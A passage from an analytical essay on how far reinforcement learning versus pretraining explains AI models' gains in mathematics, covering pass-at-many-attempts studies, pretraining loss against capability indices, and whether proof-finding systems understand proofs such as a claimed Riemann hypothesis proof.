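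Training can increase the number of problems a model solves in one attempt while reducing the number it solves in many. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 90 problems on any attempt, and never solves another ten. After training, it always solves 70 of the 100 problems and never solves the other 30. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about 9 and the trained model solves 70. With 100 attempts at each, the trained model still solves 70, but the base model solves almost all of its 90, because its chance of failing any one of them 100 times in a row is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

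Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that many of the base models' successes after many attempts were lucky. In one popular test, an American school mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 tries. When Wen's group counted an answer only if another language model also judged the reasoning sound, the trained models stayed ahead on this contest even with many attempts. A group at Nvidia led by Mingjie Liu trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and it learned to solve some puzzles on which the starting model had failed at every attempt. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. It is weaker evidence about what pretraining had left out, because the starting model was not a base model and had already learned from reasoning written out by a stronger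 model.

The two sides disagree partly about what it means for a model to have an ability already. A program that types at random gives every proof some probability, so with enough attempts it would also prove VP ≠ VNP. If a base model solves a problem once in ten attempts, it is natural to say that later training only brought out an existing ability. But if it would succeed once in 10^30 attempts, training that raises the rate to one in ten has surely added something. These experiments used much smaller models and much easier problems than the proofs of November 2026 did, so the balance between bringing out abilities and adding them may differ for those proofs.

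### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Comparisons between released models give a rougher picture of how the two stages divide the work. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss and different abilities, something that the loss doesn't measure must explain the difference. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures:

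| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four. It typically gave the true token a probability of 41.6%, compared with 40.6% for o3, yet o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). But o3 also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so the gain could reflect new ability, better use of existing ability, or just longer reasoning.

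Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the progress in open models happens without any improvement in prediction. The estimate uses 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and a formula of the form

index = a + b × loss + c × release date

where a, b and c are the numbers that fit the data best. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, and 6.9 divided by 13.3 is 52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress came from something other than a lower loss, presumably better post-training and longer reasoning for the most part. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

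Earlier kinds of post-training did much less for ability. The New Atlantis reports that the base model of GPT-4 scored 90% on an economics exam for American school students and the version trained on human preferences scored 77%, though the two performed about the same across a wide range of tests. Rewarding a model for answers that people like is unlikely to teach it much economics. When the reward instead depends on a program checking the answers, the model gets information that no text contained, namely which of its own attempts were right.

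### Thirteen models and their losses

Post-training can't fully explain the mathematical results, because pretraining was improving at the same time. Pachocki published losses for 13 models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model with a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

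The record before 2026 fits the opposite view just as well, because OpenAI's models became much more capable while their base models hardly got better at predicting the company's code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the same two models score about 126 and 152 on the capability index that Ivanov also used. Epoch AI found that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent.

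The loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The loss would take almost seven years to fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 at the earlier rate, and about one year at the later rate. The breakthroughs in mathematics came during the faster period, as one would expect if prediction supplies much of the ability. But the record covers only one company's models, and the company was also changing its post-training during this time.

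In a comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a lot of spare computing power. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up, and it may flatten again. This matters a great deal for forecasts but less for whether the models understand, which depends on what they learned, not how quickly.

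The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI says it measured loss on only a small amount of code, and the way its models divide text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage has a total loss of 900 and contains 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.9 per token. Dividing the same passage into 900 longer tokens would raise the loss to 1.0 per token, even if the model predicted the passage equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 may come from the change in tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord also raised the concern that recent models train more heavily on code and so improve most on the kind of text OpenAI measured. Ivanov tested this on open models by also measuring their losses on web text and other material, which made little difference to the result.

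A lower loss on code that the model has never seen shows that the model has found more of the code's regularities. Many of these are hard to exploit without keeping track of what a program does, so the lower loss is some evidence of functional understanding. But it doesn't show which regularities the model found, and they might include the variable names the company prefers. The tokens that have to be worked out are rare, so the average loss would hardly show whether the model got them right. When OpenAI published the record, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

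A high loss doesn't show a lack of ability either. Ivanov imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z because it gives that letter a probability of 0. Its loss becomes infinite the first time Z appears in a text, but the model could otherwise be as capable as you like.

### Finding a proof and grasping it

Sceptics can accept that the proofs are correct and new, and still hold that a system can find a proof without understanding it. Lean verified all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and nobody thinks Lean understands prime numbers. A system that proposes steps and keeps the ones Lean accepts may understand prime numbers no better than Lean does.

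The Riemann proof makes this position more plausible because checking the proof was much easier than explaining it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that he ran four separate checks of the Lean code and found no errors. He also began a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. Two days after the proof's release, the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still derived the proof's main inequality from thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could properly explain why. That is enough for anyone who only needs the result, but many mathematicians want a proof mainly for its ideas.

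Defenders can reply that checking steps, as Lean did, is easier than choosing them. Lean accepts any valid step, whether or not it helps complete the proof, so the model had to guide the search towards useful ones. In the example with ten lemmas, this guidance reduced the number of attempts from 100 billion to about 10,000. To do this for a theorem that nobody had proved, a model must favour useful steps in situations that its training text never covered, which is close to the definition of functional understanding, at least for that part of mathematics.

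People can sometimes take up a model's ideas, which also supports the defenders. Aaronson describes a new algorithm that settled a decades-old question about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points of a network at the lowest total weight. Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues say that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they then verified, simplified and clarified them. They were learning something new from the model's output, whereas DeLong already knew the economics that he read into the essays he graded. This difference counts against a sceptic who says that understanding began only when the three of them read the output, as DeLong said of the essays.

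One could test whether the system grasps why the Riemann proof works by asking which step would fail for the Davenport–Heilbronn function. This function has a symmetry much like the zeta function's, but some of its zeros lie off the critical line, so any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must use some property that it lacks. A general answer would be weak evidence, because textbooks already explain that the zeta function is a product over the primes and the Davenport–Heilbronn function isn't. The evidence would be much stronger if the system identified the exact step in a proof that no textbook contains and worked out what still follows without it. Even a perfect answer wouldn't show whether pretraining or later training had produced this grasp. Finding out would require asking the base model the same question.
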